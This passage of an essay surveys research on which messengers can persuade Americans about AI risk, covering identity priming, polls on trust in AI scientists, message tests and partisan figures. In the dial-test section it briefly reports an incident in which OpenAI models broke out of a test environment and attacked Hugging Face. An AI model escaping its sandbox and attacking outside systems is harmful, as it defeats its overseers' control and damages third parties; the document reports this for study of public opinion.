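*Party over policy* (Cohen, 2003) reports four studies in which people judged a social policy almost entirely by what they were told about their own party's position on it. That position outweighed both the content of the policy and their own ideology. The party's endorsement also changed what they assumed the policy would do and how moral it seemed. Cohen varied the party's position but didn't manipulate identity, so his result isn't evidence for priming. It suggests that voters who know their party's position need little reminding that they belong to the party.

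Cohen's participants also denied that their party had influenced them, though they thought it influenced other people. This suggests that people don't report their own reasons reliably, which matters here because most of the evidence on AI messengers consists of people saying whom they would listen to.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Telling people that a study compares Liberal and Labor supporters comes close to asking Liberals to answer as loyal Liberals. In 2019 Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson told some respondents in survey experiments what the researchers expected to find, and the results barely changed. Such guessing is therefore probably a smaller threat to the Australian findings than the lopsided exclusions.

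Neither of Unsworth and Fielding's experiments tested whether changing the active identity changes whom people listen to, because participants didn't hear from a messenger. Unsworth and Fielding recommend that right-wing leaders who accept climate science address right-wing voters, and they give David Cameron in Britain and Malcolm Turnbull in Australia as examples. They also suggest appealing to people as parents or grandparents. Their advice about leaders relies on earlier work on in-group persuasion, some of it by Mackie. It may well be good advice, but their own experiments show only that party supporters move towards the party line when they think about the party.

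### A trial on AI

Siyu Wang, an economist at Villanova University, publicly registered an experiment on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, that was due to finish in November 2026 (Wang, 2026). The plan was to recruit 600 to 800 people online and ask what they expect AI to do. A computer would then randomly assign them to one of three conditions. People in the first would identify with an economic group and reflect on their experiences as part of it, those in the second would do the same with a cultural group, and those in the third would skip this step.

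Everybody then answers the same AI policy questions on economic inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. Finally, they divide $100 between four organisations that deal with different economic and social consequences of AI. This donation is the main outcome. Its advantage over an opinion question is that giving more to one cause means giving less to another.

If Wang is right, the same technology can look like a threat to a person's wages or to his way of life, depending on which identity is on his mind. The former tyre worker might put his money into retraining after reflecting on factory work, but spend it differently after reflecting on his religion or region.

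The registry entry, last updated on 6 September, contains no results. The trial won't settle who should deliver an AI warning, because it varies which identity is active and has no messenger. People report their expectations of AI before the reflection task, so the trial can show whether an identity changes what they want done about AI but not whether it changes what they think will happen. None of the four policy areas is catastrophe or loss of human control.

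The trial could also miss a real effect. Wang calculates that with 800 people it has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.49 standard deviations in how two kinds of people respond to a prime. With 600 people, the difference would have to be 0.56. Unsworth and Fielding reported an equivalent difference between left and right of only about 0.43 in the larger Australian experiment. The trial could easily miss an effect of that size, so a null result would be weak evidence that identity doesn't matter.

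### Do identity primes hold up?

Priming has a poor reputation in psychology, which is justified for some identity primes. In 2011 Travis Carter, Melissa Ferguson and Ran Hassin reported that a small American flag on a questionnaire moved people towards Republican views, and that the effect was still present eight months later. The Many Labs project, in which dozens of research teams repeated the same set of classic experiments, tested the flag again as part of a study with 6,344 participants and found an effect close to zero.

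Less subtle appeals to national identity have had mixed results. Matthew Levendusky reported in 2018 that Americans disliked the other party less after a writing task about their shared nationality. He also found that people interviewed around the Fourth of July were friendlier to the other party. Mark Brandt and Felicity Turner-Zwinkels looked for the holiday effect in further data in 2020 and didn't find it. Their result doesn't bear on the writing task, but it suggests that the holiday may not have the same effect.

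Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, and paid them for each winning toss. Those who had first answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2% of the time, compared with 51.6% for those who had answered questions about other things. Thinking of themselves as bankers seemed to make them cheat. In 2019 Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with bankers in Asia and the Middle East and found no reliable increase in cheating.

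Self-categorization theory can explain this, because bankers in different places may have different ideas about what bankers do. The same explanation fits the left-wing Australians, whose party had gone quiet. The complaint that the theory is too flexible applies here too. Testing the explanation would require measuring beforehand what people think their group's position is, then predicting who will move and who won't.

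Many groups that matter to voters, such as a congregation or a trade, have no settled position on whether AI could kill everyone. If reminding people of their group moves them towards its view, reminding a pastor that he is a Baptist should do little to his views on extinction, because there is no Baptist view for him to move towards. A fellow Baptist who warned him could supply one, so the messenger should matter more than the reminder. An experimenter could check this by giving some churchgoers the reminder, some a warning from a fellow churchgoer, some both and some neither. The experiment would also need the same warning from an outsider, to show whether the church connection mattered.

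## Does the general public see AI researchers as outsiders?

Pollsters have plenty of data on whether people trust AI researchers, but they rarely ask whether people see the researchers as "us" or "them". The closest question in a good survey is whether AI scientists share the respondent's values, and Americans lean towards saying they don't.

### Skill and shared values

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares how Americans see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The respondents came from a probability panel, whose members a polling firm picks at random from the whole country, so the results should be more representative than those of an open web poll. They rated 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), about climate scientists in November 2023 and about AI scientists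 and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. The February 2025 survey had 1,716 respondents.

The table gives the latest average for each statement, with the wording shortened. Higher averages are always more favourable, so 2.33 on unintended consequences means people tend to think AI science causes them.

| Statement | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Gap | Climate scientists, 2023 |
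|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 | 3.62 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 | 3.29 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 | 2.99 |
| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 0.45 | 3.31 |
| Overcome their biases | 2.77 | 3.19 | 0.42 | 3.08 |
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 | 3.83 |
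| Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 | 3.22 |
| Don't cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 | 3.12 |
| Take responsibility | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0.11 | 2.90 |
| Prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 | 3.19 |
| Don't feel superior | 2.70 | 2.75 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

AI scientists score 0.26 points lower than scientists in general on competence and 0.52 points lower on shared values. The difference between these gaps is very unlikely to be due to chance. Walter and colleagues report a figure of 0.03 or 0.04 beside each average and label it a standard deviation, but a number that small on a five-point scale can only be a standard error, which measures how far an average might be off because of who happened to be in the sample. The difference between the gaps is then about four times its standard error, even on the cautious assumption that a person's answers to the two statements are unrelated.

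The scores reflect less hostility than the gaps suggest. The neutral answer is 3, and if a third of people had chosen 2 and everyone else had chosen 3, the average for shared values would be 2.67. Many respondents have probably never met an AI scientist and had no idea what one values. Scientists in general score only just above neutral on shared values. Susan Fiske and Cydney Dupree reported in 2014 that Americans saw scientists as competent but not warm, and this pattern seems stronger for AI scientists.

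Besides scoring lower on shared values, AI scientists are about half a point behind scientists in general on benefiting the respondent, benefiting the country and avoiding unintended consequences. People who dislike the technology may rate its makers lower on every good quality except competence, which is hard to deny when the product plainly works. AI scientists score almost the same as scientists in general on feeling superior to others, which suggests that Americans don't see them as an unusually arrogant elite.

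The public's coolness toward AI scientists differs little by politics. In 2025, liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher overall than conservatives did, compared with a gap of 0.85 points for scientists in general. The coolness also didn't fade as people got used to chatbots, since the overall rating of AI scientists barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Whether it has changed since the warnings of September 2026 is not known.

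### Why a low rating is only a proxy

Someone can share your values without being in your group, as the pastor's cardiologist might. In Billig and Tajfel's experiment, being grouped by a coin toss made people favour each other more than sharing a taste in paintings did. The score of 2.67 indicates that the public doubts it shares values with AI researchers. According to the theory, similarity contributes to group membership, but the score alone doesn't show that the public sees AI researchers as outsiders.

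Respondents also weren't asked to compare AI scientists with any other group. In the 2024 wave, half of the panel rated "scientists working on artificial intelligence" and the other half rated "scientists", according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024). Self-categorization theory predicts that the answers would shift if respondents had just been thinking about lobbyists, nurses, or China.

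The bigger problem with applying these ratings to AI warnings is that respondents were rating the people who build AI. A voter who fears AI has good reason to give its builders a 2 on shared values. If one of them, such as Coxon, quits and says that AI development should slow down, that rating is a poor guide to what the voter will think of him. The voter might decide that Coxon is now on his side, or that Coxon took the money for three years and now wants attention.

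### Which scientists, and who pays them

For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Public Engagement with Scientists*, Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 7,066 American adults in September and October 2025. Just over half (51.1%) agreed at least somewhat that scientists act in the best interests of the public, and Democrats were much more likely to agree than Republicans. The question was about scientists in general. The figure for AI scientists would be lower if the gap that Walter and colleagues found on trustworthiness carries over.

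Other answers in the same survey suggest that people see scientists as somewhat apart from them, and as more interested in teaching the public than in learning from it. Only 30.8% agreed that scientists enjoy interacting with the general public. Seven in ten thought scientists want to move the public closer to views that follow the science, but only 40.8% thought scientists value hearing public views that might change their own minds about the ethics of their field.

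Americans' trust in scientists on AI was low in early 2020, and it was slightly lower for industry scientists than for university scientists. Wisconsin researchers asked whom Americans trusted to keep society's best interest in mind as AI develops. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020), 23.2% mostly or very much trusted university scientists and 17.8% trusted industry scientists, compared with 9.5% for Facebook and 8.5% for Congress.

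The pollster Morning Consult asked a similar question in May 2026, of 1,501 adults. According to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, more than trusted the general public (47%) or Congress (36%). The announcement contrasts this with the heads of AI companies, whom 13% trust "a lot". That isn't a fair comparison, because it leaves out everybody who trusts the company heads "some". The 34% who don't trust them at all are a better sign of how far they have to go. (The network published the poll for a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and NVIDIA.)

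Of the people who issued the September warnings, Bengio, a university professor, best fits the word "independent". Hubinger still works at Anthropic, and Coxon had only just left. Listeners who trust independent scientists have to decide which of these men qualify, and will probably do so from a headline that calls Coxon an "Anthropic researcher". In a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, which works on public concern about AI, 42% said that AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% said they do.

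### Where experts and the public part company

The gap in outlook between the public and the AI field is easier to measure than the gap in feeling. In August 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults, and between August and October it put many of the same questions to 1,013 people who had written or presented papers at 21 AI conferences. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* has the results:

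| View | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| Worry more that regulation will be too lax than excessive | about 60% | 56% |

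The public differs from experts far more than experts differ from each other in how exciting they find AI, so comparative fit would predict that the public sees experts as "them". But half of the public and about one expert in seven were more concerned than excited, so in 2024 an alarmed researcher like Coxon held a view that was common among the public and unusual among experts. The field may have moved towards the public since then, given that more than half of researchers surveyed by November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

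Who counts as an outsider also depends on the subject, as it did for the five invented people. The public and AI experts seem to have similar views on regulation. On whether companies will develop AI responsibly, 59% of the public and 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence, compared with 39% of experts in private business. A professor who says the companies can't be trusted agrees with most Americans. The same statement from an engineer at one of those companies is more surprising, which might help his case or might make people question his motives.

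None of this shows how the public sees the experts, because Pew asked each group about AI and not about the other group. People who have never heard that experts are optimistic can't hold it against them. Their suspicions are probably about the companies, and they have lasted. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 59% still distrusted companies on AI, and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it, up from 62% in 2024.

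### Do "nerdy white men" put people off?

A blunter version of the outsider worry is that the people who warn about AI look and sound like the wrong sort of people. It came up in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who work on AI risk post. David Moss of the research organisation Rethink Priorities had published *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss, 2023). The statement, by the Center for AI Safety, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Moss and his colleagues had asked 1,101 Americans about it and sorted the reasons of the 342 who disagreed. Many of them thought that other problems mattered more or that AI wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. Relatively few called the idea science fiction.

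Moss warned that people may not know their real reasons and may make up sensible ones afterwards. In response, a commenter said he suspected that much of it came down to a question people don't mention, "are people like me concerned about AI?" He said that nerdy white men like himself did most of the talking about AI risk, so he wanted a wider range of messengers.

The person who replied agreed that an experiment with different messengers would be interesting and fairly easy to run, but said the hypothesis seemed to conflict with the evidence. If male messengers put women off, women should be less worried than men. Rethink Priorities' surveys had found that women were more inclined than men to expect harm from AI, and more supportive of regulating it and of a pause. The commenter accepted this.

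Pew found that 12% of women and 22% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51.0% of women and 45.1% of men in the Wisconsin team's October 2025 survey thought AI very or extremely risky for society. In the same survey, 60.0% of men and 45.1% of women supported industry funding for AI research.

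I̶t still doesn't follow that the messengers do no damage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of women would worry about AI after a warning from a woman and 55% after the same warning from a man, while 45% of men would worry either way. A male messenger would then worry five fewer women in every hundred, but surveys would still find women more worried than men. Researchers would have to test the same warning with different speakers to detect the effect of the messenger's gender.

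Some women may worry more because of who is behind the technology. In Pew's survey, the public thought that AI's designers take better account of men's views than of women's. Four in ten thought designers take good account of White adults' views, while a quarter or fewer thought so for Asian, Black or Hispanic adults, and about four in ten weren't sure. A woman who thinks that a few men are building AI for themselves has reason both to fear it and to distrust the men who warn her about it. The reply on the forum also dealt only with sex, not with "nerdy" or "white".

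### Whom people say they would believe

The poll that comes closest to asking about in-group messengers is *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), for which the public relations firm Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025. In the United States, 71% of respondents trusted friends and family to tell them the truth about generative AI, 68% trusted "someone like me", and 53% trusted scientists or AI researchers. 27% trusted company heads and 24% trusted government leaders.

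"Someone like me" is about as close to "in-group" as a poll's wording can get, because respondents decide for themselves what "like me" means. A Republican father may think of other Republicans or other fathers. But its lead over scientists varied by country, from 15 points in the United States to 8 in Britain, 7 in Germany and 6 in Brazil, and in China the two were level at 87%. Edelman also didn't ask the same question about another subject, such as vaccines or mortgages, so people may say they trust people like themselves about everything.

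Honesty is also a low bar, since a voter's brother-in-law may be honest about AI and know nothing about it. Edelman was interested in how to get people to use AI, and an honest friend who has tried a chatbot is a good messenger for that. But a friend who says that AI might escape human control is passing on something he read, and the voter may well ask where he read it.

Paul Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz, who studied American voters and consumers in the 1940s and 1950s, found that the mass media often reached people through better-informed acquaintances, whom they called opinion leaders. If AI warnings travel the same way, researchers might need to convince these opinion leaders.

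We don't yet know which acquaintances would be best at warning people about AI. Parents, teachers, workers who have lost jobs to AI and people who live beside data centres are obvious candidates, but no published experiment seems to have tested an AI warning from any of them. The indirect evidence is limited. When Morning Consult asked people whether they trusted AI or another source more, they chose doctors over AI by 63% to 16%, and close friends and family over AI by 61% to 16%. That is mildly encouraging for children's doctors who warn about AI, but Morning Consult didn't ask whether people would trust a doctor's warning about AI.

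People who live near data centres have complaints that their neighbours can see for themselves. In the same poll, 47% opposed having an AI data centre in their community and 34% supported it. When the proposal came with benefits including lower electric bills, 500 local jobs and money for schools, support rose to 50% and opposition fell to 24%, so the complaint is largely about the terms of the deal. A local resident would be convincing on water and electricity, but Wyer's experiments suggest that being a neighbour would add little to her credibility when she warned about human extinction.

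### A strong theme without a speaker

Campaigners have tested what to say about AI more thoroughly than who should say it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

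The method is called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. On average, each person saw each message a little over three times. Having to choose stops people from rating everything as very important, which they otherwise tend to do.

Jobs scored highest, and children also scored well, with the least variation between the three messages. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children and leave extinction out of their appeals to the public.

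The method only ranks messages against each other, so a person who puts extinction last among 18 alarming messages may still be alarmed by it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. They work for a foundation, a campaign agency and a think tank that had an interest in finding a message that works, though it's hard to see why that would have biased them against extinction in particular. The test also took place eleven months before Coxon's post, when far fewer people had heard an AI company's own staff talk this way.

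More to the point, nobody delivered the messages. Respondents read sentences on a screen, so the test can't show whether a message about jobs would do better from a laid-off worker than from Dario Amodei. It's tempting to go from "parents care about children" to "send a parent", and the second half may be right, but it needs its own evidence. An AI researcher might do perfectly well on jobs, since he can say what the next model will be able to do. Equally, a parent might do no better than anyone else on children, because the subject persuades people whoever raises it. (It was the second most popular theme even among people without children.)

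The study's focus groups suggest that the speaker could matter. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. If a researcher tells the former tyre worker that AI will take jobs, he may only look for a retraining course. If he heard the warning from a man who had worked on the next production line and had already retrained twice, he might start to see job loss as something happening to all of them. This is a guess, but it would be fairly easy to test.

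### Six sources on a Chinese social network

One experiment varied the source of a warning about AI. In April 2026, Meijuan Zhang recruited Chinese adults from an online panel and kept 635 of them after checks for careless answers. Each person spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post from Weibo, a Chinese social network, about a risk from AI (Zhang 2026, dataset *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). The post was attributed to one of six sources: scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. The risk was either visible or invisible, and a computer assigned each person to one of the twelve resulting versions.

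Participants rated their trust in AI and in science before and after the post. They also rated how credible the information was and how afraid they were of AI. The dataset includes the design and the raw answers but no findings.

About 106 people saw each source, which gave the study a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.39 standard deviations between any two sources. It could easily have missed smaller differences. A larger American experiment in 2025 compared a scientist with a journalist, but it was about AI's effect on the environment.

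Chinese results might not apply elsewhere. In Edelman's poll, 83% of Chinese respondents trusted company heads to tell the truth about generative AI, three times the American share, so an AI company that warns about AI starts with much more trust in China than in the United States. Zhang also measured how credible and how relevant people found the post, but the listed measures don't include whether they identified with whoever posted it. If scientists get higher ratings than AI companies, the ratings won't show whether readers thought the scientists were better informed, more honest, or more like themselves.

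## Which messengers count as in-group for Republicans and Democrats?

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises two rounds of dial tests on messages about AI risk. In a dial test, people in a focus group turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they react from moment to moment. Engagious, a research firm, tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in separate groups, on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August 2026.

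In the July script, the reason given to worry about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the three names with a real event. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The new script persuaded conservatives as well as liberals. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

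The tests can't show that conservatives don't listen to tech bosses. They were focus groups, and the memo gives no group sizes. No group heard a script with neither the names nor the event, so there was no control group. Between rounds, Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and had the August script admit that the risks sound like Hollywood. The script with the event might have worked just as well if it had still named Musk, Altman and Amodei.

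Engagious thinks the July script failed with conservatives because the danger sounded like conjecture and fearmongering, and that the incident made it seem real. If so, the problem was the kind of evidence, and a warning from a Republican senator might have sounded like conjecture too. Conservatives in the July groups still backed six specific policies, as liberals did, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, though they disliked "more regulation" as a general idea.

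### How far AI has become a party matter

Republicans and Democrats give similar answers about whether AI is dangerous. They differ more about what the government should do, and they differ most when a question names politicians.

The October 2025 Wisconsin survey by Eom and colleagues measured views of AI's risk to society. *AI Toplines* (2026), from AIPI, a think tank that favours regulating AI, reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of a national panel, each with about 1,300 people. Annenberg's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) is also based on the first wave. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) breaks down its February 2026 survey by party.

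| View | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| Losing control of AI is a serious risk that Congress should address | AIPI, June 2026 | 87% | 82% | 5 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |
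| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 |

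The polls differ in wording and method, so differences of a few points mean little. AIPI's question also combines two claims and offers no counterargument, which tends to raise agreement in both parties. A balanced question would probably lower agreement, but it wouldn't necessarily widen the gap. The same poll asked people to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful systems, and 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban.

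The 65-point gap on AI was the smallest among the eight issues on which Annenberg compared Harris with Trump. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the gap was 75 or 76 points. About a fifth of each party said the two would have done about the same on AI, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. Commenting on the survey, the political scientist Matthew Levendusky said the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do". In an NBC News poll at about the same time, a third of registered voters called both parties inadequate on AI, according to The Washington Times (2026).

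A change of government can quickly change which messengers each party trusts, as Pew's figures show. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Trump, that share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. About six in ten in each party distrusted companies in 2024, and that distrust also fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats. These shifts probably reflect the change of president more than anything people had learned about AI regulation.

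Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans in the four months between Annenberg's two survey waves. A Republican who complains about a data centre is in the majority of his party and can do so without sounding like a Democrat.

### Company heads

The July result is odd, because Republicans now think better of AI companies than Democrats do. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which rates the reputations of the most visible brands in America, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026 (Axios, 2026; The Harris Poll, *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings*, 2026). Anthropic's gap was 1 point, even though the company had infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Based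 on these ratings alone, Altman should have been more persuasive to conservatives than to liberals.

One possible reason is that people who distrust a company may find an admission of danger from its own boss more telling. Liberals in July could have heard Altman's warning as a confession. Conservatives, who think better of his company, may have found it harder to reconcile the warning with a firm they were starting to like. Alternatively, liberals may have been more worried beforehand and readier to accept any argument that AI is dangerous. In AIPI's June poll, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. The groups were too small and the changes too many to separate these explanations.

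Engagious tested the three men together, so conservatives may have accepted Musk but been reluctant to accept the other two. Musk campaigned for Trump in 2024 and worked for his administration in 2025, so a conservative might well see him as one of "us", while Amodei was fighting that administration in 2026. Among Americans as a whole, 38% viewed Musk favourably and 58% unfavourably in January 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Some voters may not recognise the other two men. Caltech researchers found no major party gap in awareness of the big technology companies, but significant gaps for the AI companies.

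Other polls suggest that people doubt company heads should have a say in politics. In Rainey Center's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, voters agreed by 54% to 15% that tech chief executives should stay out of politics entirely. When Morning Consult asked whose judgment on AI regulation people trusted more, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose an AI company's chief executive and 40% weren't sure. But people who used AI several times a day, 18% of the sample, preferred the chief executive by 44% to 34%.

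Washington AI Network, which published that poll, says the country is split by heavy use of AI and not by party. On nearly every question, heavy users' answers differed from the national result by 20 to 40 points. A company head's natural in-group may therefore be his own customers, who can be Republicans or Democrats and may think of their use of the product whenever AI comes up. The poll doesn't show whether heavy users would believe him if he warned them that the product could kill them.

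### How a scientist acquires a party label

Most researchers who warn about AI don't advertise a party, but listeners can assign them one based on very little information. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018) showed 808 American adults an excerpt from a newspaper opinion piece by Dr Dave Wilson, a fictional scientist. Each person read one version, which described the danger of marijuana, climate change, flu or severe weather and proposed no solution. Readers then rated Wilson on a five-point scale from very conservative to very liberal and a seven-point scale from strong Republican to strong Democrat.

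Readers rated Wilson about 0.46 points more conservative on the five-point scale when he warned about marijuana than when he warned about flu, and 0.25 points more liberal when he warned about climate change. These shifts are modest, and his average rating stayed near the middle, but readers had seen only a short excerpt that didn't mention a party, a law or a politician.

Liberals who read about marijuana placed Wilson 1.05 points further to the right than liberals who read about flu. Among conservatives, the difference was 0.43 points. Readers placed Wilson slightly on the liberal side even when he wrote about flu or the weather, so a conservative who hears a scientist for the first time may assume the scientist is a mild Democrat until something suggests otherwise.

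Readers found Wilson less credible on divisive subjects. His credibility was 0.56 points lower for marijuana than for flu, and 0.33 lower for climate change, on an eight-point scale whose labels were faulty because of a programming error. Among all readers together, his perceived politics didn't explain this. When Vraga and colleagues analyzed liberals and conservatives separately, they estimated that seeming more conservative on marijuana lowered his credibility with liberals and raised it with conservatives. This evidence is weaker because they randomly assigned the article's subject but not Wilson's perceived politics, so something else about readers who saw him as conservative could explain the result.

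The marijuana and climate warnings worked as party labels because the parties already disagreed about the danger. When Vraga and colleagues chose their topics, 75% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans worried about climate change. On losing control of AI, the gap between the parties in AIPI's poll is 5 points. Readers should therefore be able to infer little about Dr Wilson's party from a bare warning about AI, which fits the small difference that Walter and colleagues found between liberals' and conservatives' ratings of AI scientists.

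Few AI warnings come without a policy proposal, though. Coxon's fellow signatories and the organisers of petitions want slower development, treaties or tighter rules, and the parties are 22 points apart on whether the government has regulated too little. Proposing a remedy may link a researcher to a party in a way that describing the danger alone would not. Vraga and colleagues note that earlier research found mixed results on whether advocacy makes scientists look more biased, and nobody seems to have run an experiment on this with AI warnings.

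If people do attach a party label to a messenger, the label matters more to Republicans. Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023), in *Public perception of scientists*, asked 1,005 American adults to choose between two made-up scientists for a local advisory board, five times each. The scientists varied at random in sex, race, field and workplace, and half of the participants also saw whether each scientist was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. This method, called a conjoint experiment, varies all the traits at once so that the effect of each can be measured separately.

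Republicans favoured only Republican scientists. Democrats favoured Democrats and independents about equally. A researcher known as an independent would thus lose little with Democrats and gain little with Republicans, who seemed to want one of their own. Seeing the party labels also made people give less weight to a scientist's field and workplace. (Bengio, who is Canadian, can't be either a Democrat or a Republican.)

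Democrats preferred university scientists, while Republicans preferred scientists in industry. This would favour Bengio with Democrats and Anthropic's Hubinger with Republicans. One might guess the opposite from the July dial tests, but a chief executive is not a scientist, and participants in 2020 may have taken "industry" to mean a drug company.

The experiment is a limited guide to who should warn about AI. Participants chose an adviser, which is a political job, and heard no message. None of the scientists was a computer scientist. The sample leaned Democratic, and only 711 people identified with a party. Party mattered less when participants rated the scientists' qualifications, so a voter might refuse to elect a Democratic scientist and still accept that she knows her subject.

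### Populists and investors on the right

Partisans hear about AI from politicians, broadcasters and donors far more often than from a scientist on an advisory board. McQue (2026) illustrates *The AI safety debate is confusing*, an NPR guide to the factions, with six people. Only two of them are party figures, the White House AI adviser David Sacks and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Both are on the right, but they take opposite sides in the debate. A guide like this shows who speaks to each party but only suggests who counts as in-group.

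At a Washington assembly on 15 September 2026, Bannon said the United States should cut China off from its AI chips and technology first and then regulate AI at home, as Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. He also said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". That sets ordinary citizens against technology companies, so a researcher from one of those companies has to explain which side he is on.

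A week earlier Joe Allen, another populist, had spoken to a hard-right audience in Dallas. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) quotes him calling data centres an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and "invaded other companies". He seems to have meant the same sort of incident that Engagious put in its August script, but he described it in terms of the border rather than as science fiction come true. His listeners already had a "them" on immigration, so they could put AI in that group without having a view on machine learning.

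The other man on Allen's stage was Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor who co-founded the defence software company Palantir. Investors like him make a case with its own appeal to conservatives. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide by the director of a progressive institute, describes a "Tech Right" which holds that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects the biggest firms and helps China, and that one federal law should override the states. Its best-known members include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get rules that would suit it. A Republican who distrusts both Washington and large corporations can hold that view without being careless about danger, and it gives him a reason to discount a warning from Amodei in particular.

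Both camps cite China but draw opposite lessons from it. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would bind China if America restrained itself, which is the investors' argument. Yet most of those men wanted a binding international agreement, which Trump's Treasury had treated as impossible.

Trump is the strongest voice on the right, and he has mostly sided with the investors, but not all Republican senators follow him. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, describes how a "populist push" against AI by Josh Hawley of Missouri exposed a split with the president's hands-off approach. Raw Story leans left and has an interest in such splits, but Hawley's disagreement is public. The Ohio voter may therefore hear two Republicans he likes say opposite things about AI, and knowing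 that both are in-group won't help him decide which to believe.

### Labour, civil rights and growth on the left

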